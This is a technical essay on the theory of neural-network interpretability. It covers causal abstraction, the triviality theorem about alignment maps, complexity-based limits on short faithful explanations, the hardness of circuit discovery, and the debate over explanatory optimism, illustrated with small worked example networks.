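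An explanation that isn't a deduction must still be true, and in one respect its truth is harder to show. A valid deduction from true premises guarantees its conclusion, but without one, researchers must rely on interventions to show that the steps in an explanation match the steps in the network. If they define matching too loosely, a false explanation can look right. The theory of causal abstraction is an attempt to define the match precisely.

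In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson separates explanation from understanding. The quality of an explanation depends on how it relates to the phenomenon, while understanding is something a person or a field achieves. Feeling that one understands is an unreliable sign of either, since a misunderstanding can feel just as satisfying. Thompson discusses Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording's proposal that any meaningful understanding of a neural network must compress into something a person could take in, such as a textbook. She would apply this requirement loosely, because scientists may learn to use a theory that baffles them now, and a preference for simple theories will lead them away from the truth if the truth is complicated.

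A weaker standard permits short explanations of large networks but doesn't guarantee that any exist. The behavior of Putnam's peg had a short explanation because the peg was rigid, which made the positions of its individual atoms irrelevant. No theory of explanation can determine whether large networks have a property that makes their individual weights similarly irrelevant, so answering that question requires studying the networks themselves.

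## Proofs about matching a network to an algorithm

The claim that Network A counts its inputs links part of an algorithm, the count, to part of a network, the activation of h1. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when such a link is correct. It requires the algorithm to predict what the network does both when left alone and when someone interferes with it. A single experiment can therefore refute some false claims about small networks. But a proof shows that almost any claim meets this requirement if researchers may link the algorithm to the network in any way they like.

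### How causal abstraction defines a match

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes both networks and algorithms as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for computing each variable from the others. Network A is a causal model whose variables are its two inputs, two hidden neurons and output. An algorithm is also a causal model, usually with fewer variables and values. Intervening on a model means replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value and computing the other variables as usual.

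A match needs two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention I,

τ(network after I) = algorithm after ω(I)

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm. The match can be exact even though the algorithm leaves things out. Geiger and colleagues give the example of assembly code, which is a less detailed but fully precise description of what a computer's hardware does with bits of memory. They build such simplifications from three operations: ignoring a variable, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. For example, "at least one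 input is on" merges several values of Network A's count.

In practice, researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace a chosen activation with the value it would have had on another input, the source. Then they do the same to the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The proportion of cases in which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy, and an exact abstraction scores 100%. For large language models, Millière and Buckner describe the practical aim as approximate causal abstraction, which relaxes these requirements.

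A high-level variable need not have its own neuron. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the digits of a whole number. The number is a single variable, but its hundreds digit can be set to 4 without changing the other digits. Setting two different digits gives the same result in either order, and setting the same digit twice leaves only the second change. Anything that behaves this way can count as a separate part to intervene on. In a network, the alignment map separates a layer's activations into such parts, much as decimal notation separates a number into digits. The map is a reversible function that describes the activations in new coordinates, and each high-level variable is assigned some of them. To intervene on a variable, the researcher replaces that variable's coordinates and converts the result back into activations.

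### Testing Networks A and B

The algorithm "first only, or second only" computes exclusive-or correctly. It has a variable F, which is true when only the first input is on, and a variable S, which is true when only the second is on. It outputs yes if either is true. Let h1 stand for F and h2 for S, and count any network output above one half as a yes. The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0). The intervention copies the value of S in the algorithm, or h2 in the network, from the source to the base.

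| | State on base (0, 1) | State after the copy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm (F, S) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | no |
| Network A (h1, h2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 (yes) |
| Network B (h1, h2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 (no) |

Both networks give the right answer on every ordinary 0/1 input, but only Network B does what the algorithm predicts. So identical behaviour is not enough for a causal abstraction. Over all 16 combinations of base and source, copying h2 gives the predicted answer 16 times in Network B and 10 times in Network A. Network A therefore scores 62.5% for an algorithm it doesn't use, which is a reason to be careful with partial scores.

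Swapping the labels doesn't help, because no function of h1 and h2, however complicated, can recover F. Network A's hidden layer is in the state (1, 0) for both of these inputs, so any function of the hidden state gives them the same value, but F is false for one and true for the other. S can't be recovered either, for the same reason. The network's input layer does distinguish the two inputs, but its neurons already correspond to the algorithm's inputs.

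Network A does match a different algorithm, "at least one, but not both". Let P be true when h1 is 1 or more, and let Q be true when h2 is 1. The algorithm answers yes when P is true and Q is false. Interchange interventions can combine an h1 of 0, 1 or 2 with an h2 of 0 or 1. In all six combinations, the network's output, h1 − 2·h2, is above one half exactly when the algorithm answers yes. Network B can't match this algorithm under any map, because its hidden state is the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), while P is false for (0, 0) and true for (1, 1).

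This match depends on treating outputs as yes or no. Copying h1 from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) makes Network A output 2, which counts as a yes. An algorithm that outputs only 0 or 1 does not predict the 2, but "add the inputs, then subtract two if both are on" does. The two algorithms are compatible and differ only in how exact the match has to be.

### The triviality theorem

Information that the networks had thrown away was what ruled out every possible map in these two cases. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined networks that throw nothing away. They proved that, if an alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof covers interchange interventions, including ones that copy values from runs with interventions of their own, and it needs five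 assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs put a hidden layer in the same state.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer produces that answer without a tie.
- The network has a separate neuron for each variable in the algorithm, in the right order, and at least one neuron to spare in each hidden layer.
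- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Network A has only four 0/1 inputs, can produce both answers and always gives the right one. But the theorem doesn't apply to it, because it maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same hidden state and has no spare hidden neuron once F and S are assigned one each.

It takes very little to change that. Let Network C be Network A with a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1), whose outgoing weight is zero. The new neuron records the first input and has no effect on anything. Network C computes each output with the same arithmetic as before, but its hidden states for the four inputs are now all different:

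| Input | Hidden state (h1, h2, h3) | Code |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

All five assumptions now hold, so "first only, or second only" must be an abstraction of Network C. The method in the proof gives each input a code, shown in the last column, and uses an alignment map that turns each hidden state into three copies of its input's code. For example, the hidden state for the input (1, 0) becomes (2, 2, 2). F is true when the first copy is 2, and S is true when the second copy is 1. The third copy is the spare.

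An interchange intervention now mixes codes from different inputs. Copying S from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) turns (1, 1, 1) into (1, 2, 1), where both F and S are false, so the algorithm outputs no. There are 64 possible triples, and only four occur without an intervention. For each of the other 60, the map's designer works out the algorithm's output and assigns the triple to an unused hidden state that makes the network give the same answer. For instance, (1, 2, 1) could be assigned to (0, 7, 0), where the network's output is −14, which means no. No input puts the network in that state, but the definition allows the map to use it. Once all 60 triples are assigned, the algorithm passes every interchange test.

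Sutter and colleagues do the same layer by layer for networks in general. A countable set of inputs can produce only countably many hidden states, while a single coordinate can take any real value, so each state can always have its own code in every coordinate. Because a network's output changes continuously, any hidden state that clearly produces a certain answer is surrounded by a region of states that produce the same answer, and that region contains far more states than the map has used. The spare neuron keeps the base input's code during the intervention, so later layers still have the information they need for the algorithm's remaining variables.

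Most of the computation happens in the map. Whoever wrote it had to run "first only, or second only" on all 60 mixed triples and store the answers. Network C provides only distinct states to look up and a way to output yes or no.

The assumptions are fairly realistic for large networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring computer rounding, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with random initial weights almost certainly gives every input a distinct hidden state. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state. The assumption that every answer has a state that produces it can fail in theory, but other researchers have found that language models can generally produce all their possible outputs. So the easy refutation of Network A, which relied on inputs sharing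 a hidden state, may rarely work on a large model.

### Maps that researchers can find

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps, adjusting each one so that the network's answers under interchange interventions matched the algorithm's as often as possible. They compared maps that left the neurons as they were, linear maps that rotated or reflected the activation space, and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. They measured accuracy on interventions they had not used in training.

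One task was Geiger, Harding and Icard's matching problem with two pairs of objects. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. Sutter and colleagues tested how well it matched an algorithm that first checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, the accuracy of the match fell substantially in the third layer, which seems to indicate where the network stores these variables. With non-linear maps, it did not fall. Even for an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map achieved over 80%.

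An algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step stayed at about 50% under all three kinds of map. The theorem implies a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, and Sutter and colleagues suspect their maps were not powerful enough to represent it. When they cut the training set to 1,000 examples, the same kind of map reached over 99% on those examples, presumably by memorising them.

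Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records who the giver is. Of the four models tested, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of all four sizes with 100% accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every step, including the start. When they repeated the test on five other training runs of this model, they failed to find a map for one that had learned the task, which they attributed to poor training of the map.

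Their most telling test used networks they had trained to follow a known algorithm. The task was to evaluate a logical formula about three pairs of objects, which can naturally be done in two ways. The first algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third pairs both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. The second checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third pair matches, and answers yes only if both checks succeed. In a network trained to use the first algorithm, linear maps gave that algorithm a perfect score in the layer where it had been trained in, and gave the second about 75%. In a network trained to use the second, they gave the second a perfect score and the first about 65%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored perfectly or almost perfectly in both networks, which hid the real difference between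 the networks.

### How many algorithms fit one network

The theorem concerns maps of unlimited complexity, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found its many perfect mappings for exclusive-or without using such maps. According to Sutter and colleagues, several algorithms can align with the same network, and one algorithm can align with different parts of it. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, this ambiguity affects both researchers who start with an algorithm and look for it in the network and those who start with a circuit and try to label it.

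Such counts include mappings that leave no doubt about which algorithm the network runs. If a network contains two copies of a neuron, the same algorithm may fit in two places. Two algorithms may also describe the same process at different levels of detail, like the two that fit Network A. The algorithm is in doubt only when the candidates contradict each other about the same process, and a raw total of mappings doesn't show how many do.

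Interventions do eliminate some of the contradictions. On the four ordinary inputs, h1 in Network A is 1 exactly when one input is on. Someone who only watched the network might conclude that h1 detects "exactly one" and that the output copies it, with h2 playing no part. One can test this by running the network on (1, 1), where h1 is 2, and replacing h2 with its value from (0, 0). If the output only copied h1, the answer would remain no, but the output changes from 0 to 2, a yes. If h1 and h2 each stand for one yes-or-no variable, the only algorithm that passes all such tests is "at least one, but not both", apart from versions that swap the words "true" and "false".

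This uniqueness result required testing all six states and choosing to analyze individual neurons. Both are harder in larger networks. There are far too many states to test, and superposition is a good reason to look for features spread across several neurons.

### Restricting the maps to linear ones

The obvious way to prevent lookup tables is to ban maps complex enough to contain one. Linear maps are the natural choice for anyone who already treats features as directions in activation space. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps distinguished the algorithms trained into the networks from rival algorithms. The score with linear maps also tracked the 410-million-parameter Pythia model's progress on the name task, and it approached perfect only in the fully trained model.

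But some features don't seem to be linear. Researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Some of these features may still count as linear under a broader definition that allows a feature to occupy several dimensions, but banning non-linear maps risks missing real structure. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may be learning part of the task.

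Network C shows that even a linear map can be misleading. For 0/1 inputs, h3 − h2 is 1 exactly when only the first input is on, and h1 − h2 − h3 is 1 exactly when only the second is. These combinations are perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, so a rotation turns them into separate coordinates for F and S. They add up to h1 − 2·h2, which is the network's output. "First only, or second only" therefore passes every interchange test on Network C under a linear map, without a lookup table.

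The intervention that refuted this algorithm for Network A now gives the output the algorithm predicts when applied to Network C. On the base (0, 1), Network C's hidden state is (1, 0, 0), and on the source (1, 0) it is (1, 0, 1). Copying the coordinate for S from the source changes the base state to (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the output becomes 0. But the two original states differ only in h3, which the output ignores. The rotation converted part of that difference into changes in h1 and h2, which the output depends on. No input, not even a fractional one, produces the resulting state.

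Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 about "interpretability illusions" of this general kind, in which an intervention changes the output by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature. Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may come from particular evaluation methods and are not necessarily a basic flaw. The problem is easy to identify in Network C, because setting h3 to any value leaves every output unchanged, and deleting h3 turns the network back into Network A, for which the match is impossible.

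### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

The coded map for Network C has entries for four inputs and their mixtures but no entry for a fifth input, so one might require a map to succeed on inputs that weren't used to make it. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the name task. In their main experiments, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When the two sets had no names in common, even a complex map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear one did reasonably well.

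This is good evidence that the trained model contributes something that the untrained one does not, but it comes from only one task and one way of making inputs new. The maps for untrained models had passed the easier test with new sentences and familiar names, so the result depends on how different the test inputs are. A researcher has to decide which kinds of new inputs the explanation should hold for, based on where people intend to use it.

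Philosophers had a similar argument about computers. Putnam, who devised the peg example, claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of program, because one can always pair the object's successive states with the automaton's. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. Interchange interventions test for this, but the triviality theorem shows that the test is still too weak if one can tailor a map to each algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who base their account of computation on causal abstraction, argue that such questions are best approached through generalisation and prediction. On that view, a map that only reproduces answers its designer already had explains very little.

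### Comparing interpretations without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks run the same algorithm, rather than which algorithm a network runs. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They also hold that an interpretation should remain valid when components that play no causal part in the behaviour change. The neuron h3 in Network C plays no such part, so by this principle Networks A and C must have the same interpretations, and "first only, or second only" can't be one of them.

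The test for whether two models share an interpretation first alters a model's unimportant components to create a variant with the same interpretation. It then checks whether the model's activations are closer to those of its variant or to those of the other model, where "closer" means easier to convert by a linear transformation. If the two models share an interpretation, either result should be about equally likely, and the score approaches 1 over many repetitions. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

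Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised four methods based on sorting and two based on counting, and generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs scored high if they used the same method and low if they didn't. The score also reflected similarity among the sorting methods, which averaged 0.43 as a group, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting.

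On the name task, the scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. If the method holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

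The method reduces the problem of choosing a map but doesn't eliminate it. Someone must first find the circuit to know which components are unimportant, and the measure of closeness relies on the assumption that linear transformations are the ones that matter. Two models could also get a high score even if nobody can explain what either is doing.

### Whether the choice of map is a barrier

The triviality theorem gives each algorithm its own map to the network, so it doesn't show that contradictory algorithms could each pass every possible test, which would put the truth about the network's algorithm out of reach. Once researchers agree on a map, two algorithms that predict different results for the same intervention can't both be right, and researchers can run the intervention to decide between them. The disagreement the theorem leaves is therefore about which map to use.

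An alignment map has the same role as Nagel's bridge laws, and like them it needs some support besides making the match work. The coded map for Network C was made to produce the algorithm's answers and has no other support. Researchers can look for independent support by trying new inputs, deleting inactive components, and repeating the search on an untrained network. If an untrained network scores as well as the trained one, the score is no evidence about what training produced.

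The theorem is therefore a strong objection to relying on high interchange accuracy from a powerful map, which shows very little by itself. It is a weak argument for a barrier in principle. An explanation whose map was simple, chosen in advance and successful on new inputs would be much better supported, although nobody has proved that such requirements will always eliminate every false algorithm. There is also no agreed way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who trained classifiers to read information from activations faced the same trade-off for years and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They are inclined to favour linear maps for the name task, because the accuracy of those maps closely followed the model's own learning, but they admit they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

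## Whether a short explanation people can grasp has to exist

Even if researchers agreed on how to match networks to algorithms, the algorithm they found in a large network might be too long for anyone to follow. A simple counting argument proves that some networks have no short explanation that reproduces everything they do. The implications for language models are much less clear, because they depend on what the models have learned and how many mistakes people will accept in an explanation.

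### Labels that nobody can summarise

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label each whole number from 0 to 999 yes or no, and a plain list of the labels takes 1,000 bits. A description that saves at least 20 bits must use 980 bits or fewer. There are 2⁹⁸¹ − 1 strings that short, and each can describe at most one labelling. So fewer than 2⁹⁸¹/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the labellings, or one in 524,288, have such a description.

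If a network has memorised 1,000 labels, each chosen by a coin flip, then almost certainly no description of its outputs is much shorter than the list of labels. Better tools would not change this, and neither would a cleverer description language, as long as people choose the language before they see the labels.

A network that has learned parity answers yes when the number of 1s in its input is odd. That one sentence describes all 1,000 of its outputs. The network could have exactly as many neurons and weights as one that has no short explanation, so a network's size doesn't determine whether a short explanation exists.

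The memorising network still has a short, true explanation, which is that it has stored a list and looks up each number in it. This explains why it gets every training item right and why nobody should trust its answer for the number 1,000, but it doesn't specify the labels. The counting argument is only a problem for explanations that have to reproduce the outputs.

### Shorter explanations and the errors they make

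*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) includes the counting argument as a lemma and builds a more general theory on it. In this theory, an explanation is a simpler function that approximates an AI system. A function's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, since one can always add a program that translates between the two languages.

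Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the system must give a different output for at least one input. This follows almost immediately from defining the system's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes its outputs. A shorter program that matched the system on every input would contradict that definition.

The theorem still allows short, useful explanations. It compares the explanation with the shortest possible program, which may be far shorter than the list of weights. For example, a network with a million weights that computes parity has a perfect explanation one line long. Nobody has a general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so we don't know how much shorter than its weights a perfect explanation of a given language model could be. Also, the one input where the explanation fails might be a string of gibberish that no user will ever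 type.

Rao also argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. But the proof measures error at the worst input. If the outputs are yes or no, one wrong answer anywhere counts as the largest possible error. A regulator who cares about average error on realistic inputs could still ask for a short, very accurate explanation, and whether one exists would depend on the system. Rao's advice to regulators is sound either way. They should state how much error they will tolerate for each purpose, with stricter limits for riskier uses, instead of demanding "full explainability".

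Tolerating errors helps a bit when labels are random. A fixed description has less than a 1 in 2¹⁸⁰ chance of getting 750 or more of 1,000 coin flips right. There are fewer than 2¹⁶¹ descriptions of 160 bits or less, so fewer than one labelling in 500,000 has a description that short which is 75% accurate. Rao claims the same limit for descriptions nearly as long as the full list, but this can't be right. Listing 600 of the labels and giving the other 400 whichever label is more common among them takes about 601 bits and gets at least 800 right. The calculation in the proof supports the limit only for descriptions up to about 18% as long as the list.

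Many AI systems take numbers as inputs and respond smoothly to small changes in them. Rao shows that one can approximate such a system by dividing the space of inputs into a grid and listing one output per cell. With ten cells along each side, this takes 100 cells for two inputs and 10 billion for ten inputs. Rao concludes that systems with many inputs are especially hard to explain. But a grid is only one way to write an explanation. "Take the average of the inputs" is equally short for ten inputs or ten thousand. Rao also states a lower limit on an explanation's error for every smooth function, but a function that always outputs 3 is smooth and has a short, perfect description. The limit could only apply to the most complicated smooth functions.

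Two other results are more encouraging. If a system's inputs have 1,000 dimensions but realistic inputs lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the number of cells grows with the tenth power of the required precision instead of the thousandth. An explanation that only has to hold near one input also never needs to be longer than one that holds for all inputs. Rao makes the stronger claim that the length of a local explanation grows only logarithmically with the required precision. This holds when a single output is accurate enough for the whole neighbourhood. When it isn't, the explanation needs many cells again, and the proof leaves out the space needed to store their outputs.

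### Four conditions that cannot hold together

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the AI's performance to the picture. They prove that an AI and its explanation can't satisfy four conditions at once, and call this the Fundamental Quadrilemma:

- The AI works in a complex environment, where the correct outputs are hard to describe even for someone who knows the inputs.
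- The AI performs well there.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful, so that a fixed procedure can use it to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as desired.

Interpretability is notoriously difficult to define. Suzuki and Wang avoid the problem by using only the length of the explanation, on the grounds that an explanation has to be reasonably short before anyone can interpret it. For an input x with correct output y, their theorem is

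−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives the correct output, and ℓ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does with this input. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI or the input.

The inequality holds because a faithful explanation can be used to compress the correct output, y. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities and assign short codewords to likely outputs, so a codeword of about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits is enough to specify y. The explanation and the codeword together describe y, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest description of y.

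Suppose the correct reply to a prompt is a particular list of 1,000 coin flips, which the AI has memorised and always gives. The codeword then takes no bits, so the explanation must be about 980 bits long, ignoring the constant. But if the prompt asks for 1,000 fresh coin flips, the AI should give every list the same probability. The codeword then takes 1,000 bits, and "all lists are equally likely" is a short and completely faithful explanation. Detail that the AI has stored and can predict therefore makes a long explanation necessary, while pure noise does not.

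Suzuki and Wang think that complexity is unavoidable for language and images, and that people won't give up good performance or readable explanations, so they have to give up complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for an application, and they want governments to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. A simplified substitute for the AI can still have a completely faithful explanation if people accept its worse performance.

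A model's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation of it, and Suzuki and Wang estimate how long it would take to read them. Someone reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would read about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion weights, very small by 2026 standards, takes up 28 billion bits even at four bits per weight, so reading it would take seven years.

The theorem doesn't show that a faithful explanation has to be anywhere near that long, however. One can always describe an answer by writing it out, so C(y|x) can't be much larger than the answer. For a single prompt, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the correct answer, and a 300-word answer takes little more than a minute to read. The required length can be much greater when the answer is an image or a whole book. An explanation of the whole model would presumably have to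 be much longer, because it would need the facts behind all its answers, but Suzuki and Wang show only that it must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one prompt.

The theorem also covers only completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation, and it is a big one, because a user might be happy with an explanation that is right 99% of the time. Nobody yet knows how quickly the required length falls for large models as people accept more error, though researchers have begun to measure how explanation length relates to provable accuracy in small ones.

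### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A short explanation might exist without anyone being able to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how the time needed to find circuits grows with network size in multi-layer perceptrons, which are made of plain layers of neurons, like Networks A and B.

They found that many searches are intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. This assumes the conjecture P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe is true. One intractable task is to find the smallest circuit that, by itself, produces the network's output for a given input.

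An invented network shows why finding the smallest circuit can be difficult. Its neurons are either on or off, and it checks whether a conference's interpreters cover every language needed. The first layer has a neuron for each of 40 interpreters, and the input turns them all on. The second layer has a neuron for each language, which turns on if the neuron for at least one interpreter who speaks it is on. The network outputs yes if every language neuron is on. The smallest circuit that still outputs yes has to include the smallest team that covers every language. There are about a trillion possible teams to search, and computer scientists know of no method that always avoids this kind of search as the list of interpreters grows.

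Adolfi and colleagues found that many circuit searches remain intractable even when some features of the network or circuit, such as the number of layers, are small. Settling for a circuit close to the smallest doesn't generally make the search tractable either. If the circuit has to work for every input, even checking a proposed circuit can be infeasible, since 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations.

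Some more modest searches are tractable. One is for a quasi-minimal circuit, which contains at least one neuron that it can't do without. If neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, until none are left, the removal of some single neuron must break the circuit, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. If the circuit still works halfway through the list of removals, there is a breaking point later in the list, and if it doesn't, there is one earlier. Repeatedly halving the list in this way finds a breaking point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. It is also tractable to find neurons that respond to all the inputs in one set and none in another, because each neuron can be checked separately.

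A quasi-minimal circuit can contain many useless parts. In the conference example, it might include one essential interpreter and a dozen who speak only languages that others already cover. An engineer could use such a circuit to find where an intervention is sure to have an effect, but it wouldn't necessarily be a concise explanation.

These hardness results may not apply to the networks people train. A proof that a search is intractable only has to show that some networks encode hard puzzles, and training might never produce those networks. Worst-case hardness has not prevented training itself, for example. Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1992) that finding weights to fit a set of examples is intractable in the worst case even for a network with three neurons, but engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights.

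This precedent isn't a guarantee, though. The conference puzzle is hard because the interpreters' languages overlap, so there are many ways to replace one person with others. Language models have overlaps too. When researchers delete an attention head, later components can make up for it. Nobody has proved whether finding the smallest circuits in trained networks is easy or hard.

### Understanding the training instead of the network

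Some researchers think people should try to understand how a network learns instead of how it works once trained. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and in their view nobody can say how it recognises a cat except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. They conjecture that brains are similar, so that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be far easier to understand than what it has learned. They would like neuroscientists to study those rules instead of how the brain works.

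People who doubt that a short explanation has to exist mainly argue that most of the information in a capable network comes from the world, which is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No short principle implies all this, and people have similar knowledge about tens of thousands of other kinds of object.

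Lillicrap and Kording also compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long written instruction books about Go, but none has reduced it to a comparably short set of rules. However many rules a book contains, the ones it leaves out still matter. Image classifiers seemed more like Go, because researchers at the time could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

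The comparison with gases doesn't reassure them, because atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of past events, whereas a brain cell can carry the effects of events from an animal's whole life. They accept that a rough mid-level description might predict something like eye movements, but they doubt that any compact description could do the brain's harder tasks. People who study networks as complex systems often share this doubt.

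The same training code could produce Network A from one set of random starting weights and Network B from another, so someone who understood the code perfectly still wouldn't know which had resulted, or what the network would output when both inputs were 0.5.

AlphaZero is a more dramatic example of the problem. This DeepMind program started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. If the training is exactly repeatable, then the rules, the training code and the number that starts its random choices together determine every weight. They would fit in a fairly short document that completely describes AlphaZero, so by the measure used in the length theorems, AlphaZero isn't very complex. Yet the document would be useless to a player who wanted to know why AlphaZero had just sacrificed a knight, because getting the answer from it would mean repeating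 the whole training run.

A short description can be perfectly faithful and still explain almost nothing to a person because it takes too much work to use. Length theorems based on Kolmogorov complexity don't account for this work. Suzuki and Wang name the omission as their other main limitation and suggest studying running time next. Because of it, the theorems treat some systems as simple even though no one can understand them in practice. A somewhat longer explanation may also be much better than a shorter one if people can use it quickly.

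Lillicrap and Kording do not claim to have shown that understanding trained networks is impossible. They imagine an intermediate language in which programmers could write a good image classifier without training it. Such a language would be useful, but requiring one is a very demanding test of understanding. Physiologists understand how a heart pumps blood, although they can't build a living one. Lillicrap and Kording also consider the possibility that some future AI will understand such networks but people never will. If the task is impossible, they would like someone to prove it, which the length theorems have not done so far.

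### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is close to the opposite conjecture. It applies only to systems that contain what they call implicit explanatory knowledge. A network that has memorised coin flips contains none, so the counting argument is not a counterexample to the principle.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the general idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps minds above some threshold can similarly understand one another. The analogy is suggestive, but simulation is much easier than understanding. With enough paper, a person could carry out every multiplication in a language model by hand without learning why it refused a request. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that if the principle is convincingly refuted, researchers should reconsider whether to work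 on mechanistic interpretability.

There is better evidence for the weaker claim that some shorter description exists. Suppose someone trains a network on 500 of the numbers from the opening example, and it labels the other 500 correctly. If the labels were coin flips, the chance of this would be 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰. The network must have found some regularity, and a regularity makes a shorter description possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe structure in a system as compressibility, but they note that a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original. And a capable network may have a great many regularities, as good Go has a great many rules, with no small set that explains most of its behavior.

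The weak form of the principle has since appeared in a mathematical theory. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, 2026) treats interpretability as a search for the shortest explanation that is faithful enough. It proposes explaining a model part by part, with each explanation accurate enough to reconstruct what the part does. One way to make progress, called compressive refinement, is to reorganise the model into simpler parts that together still do the same thing.

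For parity, for example, a table of all 1,000 labels takes 1,000 bits. Nine exclusive-or units in a row can produce the same labels, with each unit combining the result so far with the next digit. The table for exclusive-or takes four bits and is written only once. The units have 18 inputs in total, and five bits are enough to specify where each input comes from, so the wiring takes 90 bits and the whole description takes 94. This description is also better for a human reader, because anyone who understands one unit and the wiring can work out the rest.

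But reorganising a model into a shorter description could produce parts that are harder for people to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore consider both the length of the description of the parts and wiring, which a computer can try to reduce, and the difficulty of relating each part to human concepts, which varies from person to person. A refinement improves the explanation only if it reduces the length by at least as much as it increases the difficulty.

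Gauderis and colleagues use weak Explanatory Optimism here. Any system of description gives shorter codes to some structures than to others. They recommend giving the shortest codes to structures that people are likely to understand, such as those with few active parts, few dimensions, or a clear hierarchy. They prove that if the code ranks models in the same order as how hard they are for people to understand, every refinement that shortens the description also improves the explanation.

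The guarantee is correct, but it follows directly from its condition, that shorter descriptions are always easier to understand. The hard part is designing a code that meets this condition. Whether anyone can do that for a large model is very close to the question that optimists and pessimists disagree about. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge this and say that none of their formal results assume the principle is true.

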